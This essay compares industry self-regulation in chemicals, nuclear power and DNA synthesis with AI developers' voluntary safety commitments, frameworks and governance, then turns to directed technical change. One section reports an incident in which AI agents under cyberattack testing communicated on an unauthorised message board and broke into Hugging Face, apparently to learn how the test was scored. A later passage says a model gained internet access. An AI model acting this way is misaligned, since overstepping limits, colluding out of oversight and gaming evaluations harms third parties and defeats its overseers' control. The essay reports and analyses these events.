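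A regulator may do less when an industry body is effective. GAO found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's reviews as a substitute for its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. In about 12 cases over two years, it also decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. Unlike the NRC, INPO does not publish its notices, so the public never saw these warnings. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless. INPO's officials argued that publicity would make utilities less open with its inspectors, which is plausible, but secrecy prevents the public from checking how well INPO does its job.

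### How much credit INPO deserves

The United States has not had a major nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, and its plants have become much more reliable. Between the early 1970s and 2010, their electricity output rose from less than half to almost 91 per cent of what they could have produced at full power. Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that unplanned shutdowns declined faster after the accident, and that the risk of one fell most at the plants where it had been highest. INPO's pressure on the worst performers would produce this pattern.

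The absence of a major accident is weaker evidence that self-regulation worked than it seems. To take invented figures, if each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a major accident every year, and nobody did anything to reduce it, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance of 40 years without one. The decline in unplanned shutdowns is better evidence, because shutdowns happen often enough to show a trend.

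Other changes could explain much of the improvement. The NRC changed its own oversight after the accident. Mergers and management contracts reduced the number of companies operating plants from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, which spread common procedures. State regulators began to pay owners more when their plants ran more of the time, and competitive electricity markets had a similar effect. Researchers could compare members with non-members in chemicals, but they can't in nuclear power because every utility joined INPO.

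Some of these changes may not have made a severe accident less likely. Taylor and Wolak estimate that a nuclear plant costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. In a shortage the market price can reach $3,000, so an owner is tempted to keep running a plant that should shut for repairs. When regulators base the price on the owner's costs, as they once did almost everywhere, the owner gains little from taking that risk. Protection from competition probably also helped INPO in its early years, because the utilities had less to lose by being frank with one another.

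Other industries have looked at INPO as a model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). NEI Nuclear Notes (2011) welcomed the idea on behalf of the nuclear industry. Ellis was less hopeful. In a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, he set out to explain both the model's success and why others can't copy it.

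### Why nuclear start-ups hesitate to join

INPO may have trouble repeating its success even within nuclear power. In April 2026, Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors that belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Most of the others had not committed to joining or did not answer when Camacho asked.

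Some of their reasons are practical. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and many start-ups plan small ones with different cooling systems. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how it would oversee such reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that start-ups question any expense that doesn't directly help their profits, and that they have not yet seen how INPO's advice can save money. Established utilities know that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

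A start-up also has less to lose than a utility with a dozen reactors, although an accident at the start-up could ruin both. This is a new form of the free-riding problem, since the established companies have more to gain from the newcomers joining INPO than the newcomers do. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said it had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was talking to another five, so its membership may still catch up.

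The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, is also changing. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend a plan to reduce NRC inspections. His argument holds for existing plants, but a company that has never run a reactor has no record of safe operation. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). New designs are also arriving quickly, with five achieving a sustained chain reaction between June and early November (POWER Magazine, *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy*, 2026).

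### How DNA suppliers screen their orders

Biologists can order genes online from companies that make DNA. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that this technology could help someone make a dangerous virus. Biologists had restrained themselves before, notably at the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, and private organisations again acted first. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces voluntary screening of DNA orders to software that private organisations developed for DNA suppliers in the mid-2000s.

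Some DNA suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which one member, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, describes as an industry-led group with a standard protocol for screening orders. To screen an order, a supplier compares the requested sequence with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA from dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. It needs both checks because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus.

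It is uncertain how much of the market the consortium covers. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Presumably fewer do so now. Partial coverage is also less useful in DNA synthesis than in chemicals. If four-fifths of factories cut their pollution, the air gets much cleaner, but someone planning an attack needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

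Screening DNA orders takes staff and time, and honest customers get nothing extra for it, so a company that skips it can charge less or deliver sooner. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the US government acknowledges in its latest policy that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market. They may also see an advantage in rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts regulatory capture among the risks of making screening compulsory.

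### From voluntary screening to public rules

The US government has so far relied on its power as a funder. In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which scientists with federal life-science grants could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed its screening rules (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. A presidential order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing the framework, and the White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

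The new policy will take full effect in October 2027. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has tested. The policy extends to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

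Scientists welcomed the change with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US issues new rules on synthetic DNA") (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT regretted that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding, and hoped that it would lead suppliers to screen everyone. The policy does not require suppliers to do this, and a later administration could revise it.

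A law could close that gap. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The bill would apply to all suppliers selling to American customers and provide for audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Civil penalties could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organisation. In June researchers, national security experts and former White House officials also called for compulsory screening, in a letter reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). By mid-November Congress had not passed the bill or a similar House bill.

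The British government published screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* includes this guidance and describes parallel efforts in the European Union and New Zealand. The center expects American rules to influence suppliers elsewhere too, because a foreign company that wants American customers may have to screen.

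### Comparing the three industries

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Large firms joined; most firms did not | Every utility with a plant; few of the pilot start-ups | Some suppliers; others compete without screening |
| Outside checks | None required until 2005, then certification | INPO's reviewers, plus separate NRC inspections | Suppliers vouched for themselves; NIST will test them under the 2026 policy |
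| Penalties | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Embarrassment, costlier insurance and, from the NRC, closure | Loss of federal funding for buyers, in full force from October 2027 |
| Who bears the harm | The firm bears much of an accident; neighbours bear the pollution | The owner loses its plant and other owners contribute, but the public bears the rest | Almost entirely the public |

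Who bore the harm seems to explain these cases better than outside checks and penalties do. Chemical companies prevented more of the accidents that cost them money, even when the industry's code had no outside checks or penalties. They did not make the same progress on pollution, and certification did not noticeably reduce it when it was introduced. Nuclear utilities, which could lose a plant worth billions, accepted the most intrusive inspections of the three industries. But nuclear power also had few owners, limited competition and a strong regulator, and three industries are too few to show which factor mattered most.

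Of the three industries, DNA suppliers have the weakest financial reason to prevent harm. If someone used synthetic DNA to start an epidemic, the supplier would bear a tiny fraction of the losses, and investigators might never identify it. A shared reputation gives suppliers some reason to be careful, but firms that skip screening benefit from it too. The government therefore has more reason to penalize suppliers that don't screen than it has to impose penalties in chemicals or nuclear power. Yet the penalties in the 2026 policy fall mainly on buyers who receive government funding, so a supplier that sells only to privately funded customers can ignore the rules without losing sales.

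## Have AI companies kept the promises they made voluntarily?

Researchers were able to test Responsible Care using a public register of factory emissions. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so anyone checking a developer's promises depends largely on what the developer publishes.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, accepted eight voluntary commitments at the request of the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders test them too, and report publicly on what the models could do. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

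*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording of the commitments. A company earned a point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it met the indicator.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scoring zero.

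A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may keep its defences secret so as not to help thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and so have few weights to protect. A high score doesn't prove that a company kept its promises either, because Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had released. A company may publish a policy on insider threats without following it.

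The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without signing, because Wang and colleagues had no group of non-signatories for comparison. Part of the search went back to the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for work it had begun before the commitments existed. Early signatories scored higher than late ones, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. But those six include the largest developers, which had the most staff for such work and the most public attention.

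Vague wording made the commitments easier to keep. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best, so a company could release a series of slightly weaker models that the commitments didn't cover. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments set a specific goal, define what evidence would show that a company had met it, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

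Later assessments have also been critical. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an AI Safety Index in which outside experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than people. The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns against the race to build such systems. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act and American rules on medical devices, and considered voluntary commitments by leading developers the weakest in design.

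Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgement, but they use a helpful test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The test requires that outsiders can see what a company does, that the company has to justify itself to a competent body, and that this body can impose consequences. The 2023 commitments partly met the first condition and did not meet the other two.

### How a safety framework works

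Companies have made more specific promises in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within months. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) calls the idea an "if-then" commitment. The company names a dangerous ability before any of its models has it, tests for it, and adds safeguards once a model has it.

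One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. Such a model needs filters that block dangerous questions and answers, controls on who may bypass the filters, and better protection against theft. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards are not ready.

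An if-then promise requires little of a company until the danger arrives, so the company can make it early, and outsiders know in advance what should trigger it. But someone has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and Anthropic found this harder than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

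In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It had developed new filters to comply with its own policy. This is good evidence that a voluntary framework can change what a developer does, at least when the cost is moderate, as Anthropic says it was.

In the same month, however, the company narrowed the security standard that went with those safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and from 14 May 2025 it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters. That reasoning may have been right, but Anthropic was able to relax the standard just when the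 company needed to meet it.

### Anthropic's retreat from acting alone

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back AI development regardless of what its rivals did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the old rule required the company to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

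Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company could also no longer do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

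Anthropic gave two further reasons. First, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, so it had not taken the action that Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt. Second, some safeguards at the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. The research organisation RAND had described security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

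GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* mentions another justification for the new policy: the old one gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This was a real flaw, but the new policy only reduces it, because some of its duties still begin when Anthropic decides that a model has crossed a threshold.

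In place of the old promise, Anthropic made commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
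| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Of these situations, Anthropic has the most freedom in a close race against a careless rival, which is also the most dangerous situation in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

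Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, roughly a doubling of its pace. It revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Since the July change, steady overall progress does not count as acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that a steady trend does not indicate runaway improvement. A critic could reasonably object that AI might be doing most of the research before the promise takes effect.

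The new policy does require more openness. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and set itself public goals. It published its first risk report in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August and included a section on how its own conclusions might be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways round its biological weapons filters. The goal was to match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic kept these promises, although it wrote the goal itself and was the one to judge that it had been met. It must submit a report to outside reviewers only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps to oversee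 the company asks for a review.

Critics saw the February change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes it as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

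In its defence, Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it changed the text openly rather than secretly breaking it. But the old promise was valuable mainly because it applied even if rivals kept going, and Anthropic withdrew it for that reason. This is stronger evidence against self-regulation than a careless company breaking a promise would be, because Anthropic had made restraint part of its identity and still concluded that it could not promise to stop alone.

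### What other developers allow themselves

OpenAI had written a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework ten months earlier. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

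These clauses have some logic, because a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm if a rival's model already gives anyone a recipe for a poison. OpenAI's conditions also make it harder for the company to weaken its commitments quietly. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one effectively sets the minimum for all of them. Each company also judges for itself whether the danger has changed, and it could gain customers by concluding that it has.

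Some revisions tightened the rules. In 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, while OpenAI stopped covering mass persuasion in its own and left it to other policies. The two companies had much the same evidence but moved in opposite directions on a similar risk. A shared industry code would have required them to resolve the difference, or at least explain it.

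### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

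OpenAI scored highest on its 2023 commitments, which included testing models for cyber capabilities and for how well people could control them. It was running such a test when the break-in happened. The scorecard measured whether companies had published evidence of testing, which is a poor indicator of whether they could contain the models they tested.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the attack. In emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If this account is right, OpenAI had the inside knowledge that gives firms an advantage in regulating themselves, but lacked the motive to use it.

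The aftermath was somewhat more encouraging. OpenAI acknowledged the incident and called it a "warning shot", and METR published its findings the next month, so outsiders learned much more than the public learned about leaded petrol in the 1920s. But an attack on another company is hard to hide, so this openness is less impressive than it would be if only OpenAI had known about the incident.

OpenAI was also sued over the incident. Duball describes a class action whose lawyers argue that the break-in violated a computer fraud law and that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026) that the state also sued on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Neither case has established that OpenAI broke the law. If the plaintiffs win, the courts will have given other developers a stronger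 financial reason to contain their agents. No voluntary framework obliges a company to compensate the people it harms.

### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI stopped some of its work three times in the following months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and testing of its most capable models, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Rugaber and colleagues report that during this second pause it also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

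OpenAI changed its practices when it resumed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models constantly test the barriers around them. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company has also begun to write safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

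Anthropic has held models back too. In the spring of 2026 it kept its Mythos model from the public because of safety concerns (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A pause in release protects the public from misuse of the new model, but it does not by itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally.

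These decisions are evidence that competition does not always prevent restraint, because two leading rivals gave up time or sales though no law required it. However, OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks or less and followed alarming incidents, after which even a purely selfish company might have stopped. Each company also decides for itself when it is safe to restart.

Amodei thinks one careful company can change others by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has a stake in this claim, but skilled researchers are scarce enough for the method to work. It will work best for practices that researchers notice and that are easy to copy. Amodei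 does not rely on example alone, and in the same essay he calls for legislation on testing, outside evaluators and the speed of development.

### The White House accord of 2026

Companies helped to write the most recent set of joint promises, the accord of 29 September 2026. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the idea and circulated a draft. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia gathered support for it among the guests at a White House lunch. President Trump signed the one-page text with Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

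The accord has four clauses, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. It originally had no deadlines. The six companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Clause | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
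|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models, in training and in use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and keep them from hacking into other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
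| Outside auditor | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that the companies would behave because their own businesses were at stake. "They're really going to be policing each other," he said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But none of the accord's four clauses provides for companies to inspect one another, as American nuclear utilities do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

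Supporters regard the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg said it was a start that the whole industry could agree on, and according to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with freedom to innovate, including freedom to invent better safety methods. The accord provides for outside auditors, an important improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no verification mechanism.

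Critics answer that vague promises won't change the incentives. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on technology and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before.

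The public shares some of this doubt. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It also reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation gives people a reason to distrust an accord that depends on goodwill between the president and the donors, though it does not prove that Brockman's company received lenient treatment.

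The wording of the audit clause is a more practical weakness. The auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a developer with a low standard could pass easily, as a chemical company could under Responsible Care. The minimum standards due in January matter more than the hiring of auditors, because they will determine what auditors can fault.

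The task force gives the government a small role in supervising this. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who distrusted the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. The task force secured dates that the accord had lacked, but only by agreement, and it cannot fine a company that ignores them.

### Can a company's own structure bind it?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to guard against the temptation of profit by giving people without a financial stake the power to overrule their executives.

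OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation, and when it later created a commercial arm, the non-profit's board kept control. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

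The evidence that this was a defeat for safety is mixed, though many people saw it as one. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded in 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is better evidence about who held power at the company. The directors had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not sustain the decision because the company was worth little without its staff. Many employees also held shares whose value depended on its commercial success. A board that wanted to halt a dangerous project might face the same staff revolt.

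In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its non-profit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring in October. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

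The attorneys general obtained further conditions. On safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and a safety committee under the foundation can stop the release of a model. These protections are stronger than those OpenAI first proposed, and state officials can act if the company ignores them. OpenAI's structure therefore now binds it partly because public authorities insisted. However, employees could still threaten to leave, as they did when they defeated the board in 2023.

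Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares designed to let them choose a majority of the board over time. Anthropic also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This provision protects the company against incompetent trustees, but it also lets shareholders remove the trust's restraint on the company if enough of them agree.

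The trust has specific duties under Anthropic's safety policy, and the company added to them in April 2026. The trustees approve outside reviewers and can demand a review of a risk report. If Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This gives the trustees a say over the argument Anthropic used to justify its retreat in February. But the board only has to consult them on changes to the policy itself. If they oppose a weaker policy, their main remedy is their power over who sits on the board.

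Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion. The company had warned investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that the autonomy of its models could increase the harm they did. It had also activated part of its safety policy before the sale, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The trust kept its role in the policy after the offering, at least at first, as Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

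The company paused the release of new models 11 days after its shares began trading. Fortune reported that the shares had fallen below the offer price in their first week, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it. Investors evidently did not abandon the company over the pause, although share prices move for many reasons. The pause was an easy test of the trust because the chief executive himself announced it. The trust would face a harder test if the trustees wanted a delay that he and the new shareholders opposed.

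## How do large firms shape which technologies are developed?

One of the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 was to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change. The commitment set no amount or deadline, so each company could decide how much of its research to devote to these challenges. Companies make most decisions about what to research, in AI and other fields, because they pay for most research.

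### Who pays for research

Businesses carried out 77 per cent of American research and development (R&D) in 2024 and paid for 75 per cent of it, according to NCSES's *Executive Summary*, an overview of American science by a federal statistics agency. American R&D spending totalled an estimated $993 billion that year (NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* has the full series). Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, businesses accounted for 73 per cent of R&D spending in 2024, up from 67 per cent in 2010.

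Public funding for R&D has recently been shrinking. The OECD (2026) estimates that its members' government R&D budgets fell by 4.1 per cent in 2024, after inflation. In the nine countries that had reported 2025 figures by March 2026, budgets fell by more than 5 per cent. Meanwhile, the OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* (2026) reports that 60 of the largest corporate spenders raised their R&D spending by 6 per cent in 2025.

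Companies have less control over the early stages of research. About two-thirds of American R&D is experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products. Basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind, makes up about 15 per cent. The federal government is still its largest funder, providing 40 per cent of the money against 34 per cent from business. But the government funded 63 per cent of basic and applied research combined in the mid-1960s, and by 2022 business funded half (NCSES's *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022* (2025)).

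AI development is much more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies made 87, and universities working alone made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. Researchers choose the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or many citations, so the list represents the leading edge of the field better than the whole field.

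Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*). The companies that own chips do not always decide how they are used, and the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). A university with an unusual idea can therefore rent computing power, but it may have to do so from a company that sells a competing product.

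### Directed technical change

A company choosing between research projects will usually prefer the one it expects to earn more from. The economist Daron Acemoglu turned this observation into a theory of directed technical change, which he set out in full in 2002. In his model, inventors can make better machines for either of two groups of workers, A and B, who produce different goods. The profit from inventing for A, divided by the profit from inventing for B, is

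profit ratio = (price ratio)^(1/*β*) × (size ratio)

The price ratio compares the prices of the goods the two groups produce. The size ratio compares the number of workers in each group. *β*, a number between 0 and 1, is the workers' share of the income from the goods.

Inventors gain from serving groups whose goods are expensive and from serving large groups. These two effects often conflict, because a small group's goods tend to be scarce and therefore expensive. Suppose that *β* is one half and that group A's goods cost twice as much as group B's. The price effect alone makes inventing for A four times as profitable as inventing for B. But if B has five times as many workers, inventing for A is only 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, times as profitable, so inventors will do better by serving B. Market size generally matters more than price when buyers can easily switch between the two kinds of goods, since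 scarcity then raises prices only a little.

Studies of real industries have found both effects. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn showed in 2004 that drug companies brought out more new medicines in the categories whose potential markets were growing as the American population aged. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2016 that carmakers patented more clean technology when fuel became more expensive, and that companies that had worked on petrol and diesel engines tended to keep working on them.

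The third part of the theory is that an early lead can persist by reinforcing itself. Each discovery makes the next one in the same field cheaper, and suppliers, training courses and customers' habits adapt to the leading design. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) describes how this happened with deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Researchers had many of its main ideas by the 1980s but could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s, partly because they needed fast graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. Deep learning's success then attracted money for more data and better chips, which further increased its appeal relative to other methods.

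Continuing to develop an alternative technology would protect society if the leading design turned out to have a serious fault, but whoever funds that work gets only a small part of the benefit. In a later model by Acemoglu, which Klinger and colleagues summarise, researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would be better off if some of them worked on alternatives.

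People who cannot pay for an invention add nothing to its market, however much they need it. Of the 1,393 new drugs that reached the market worldwide between 1975 and 1999, only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which mostly affect the poor.

### A worked example: two research paths

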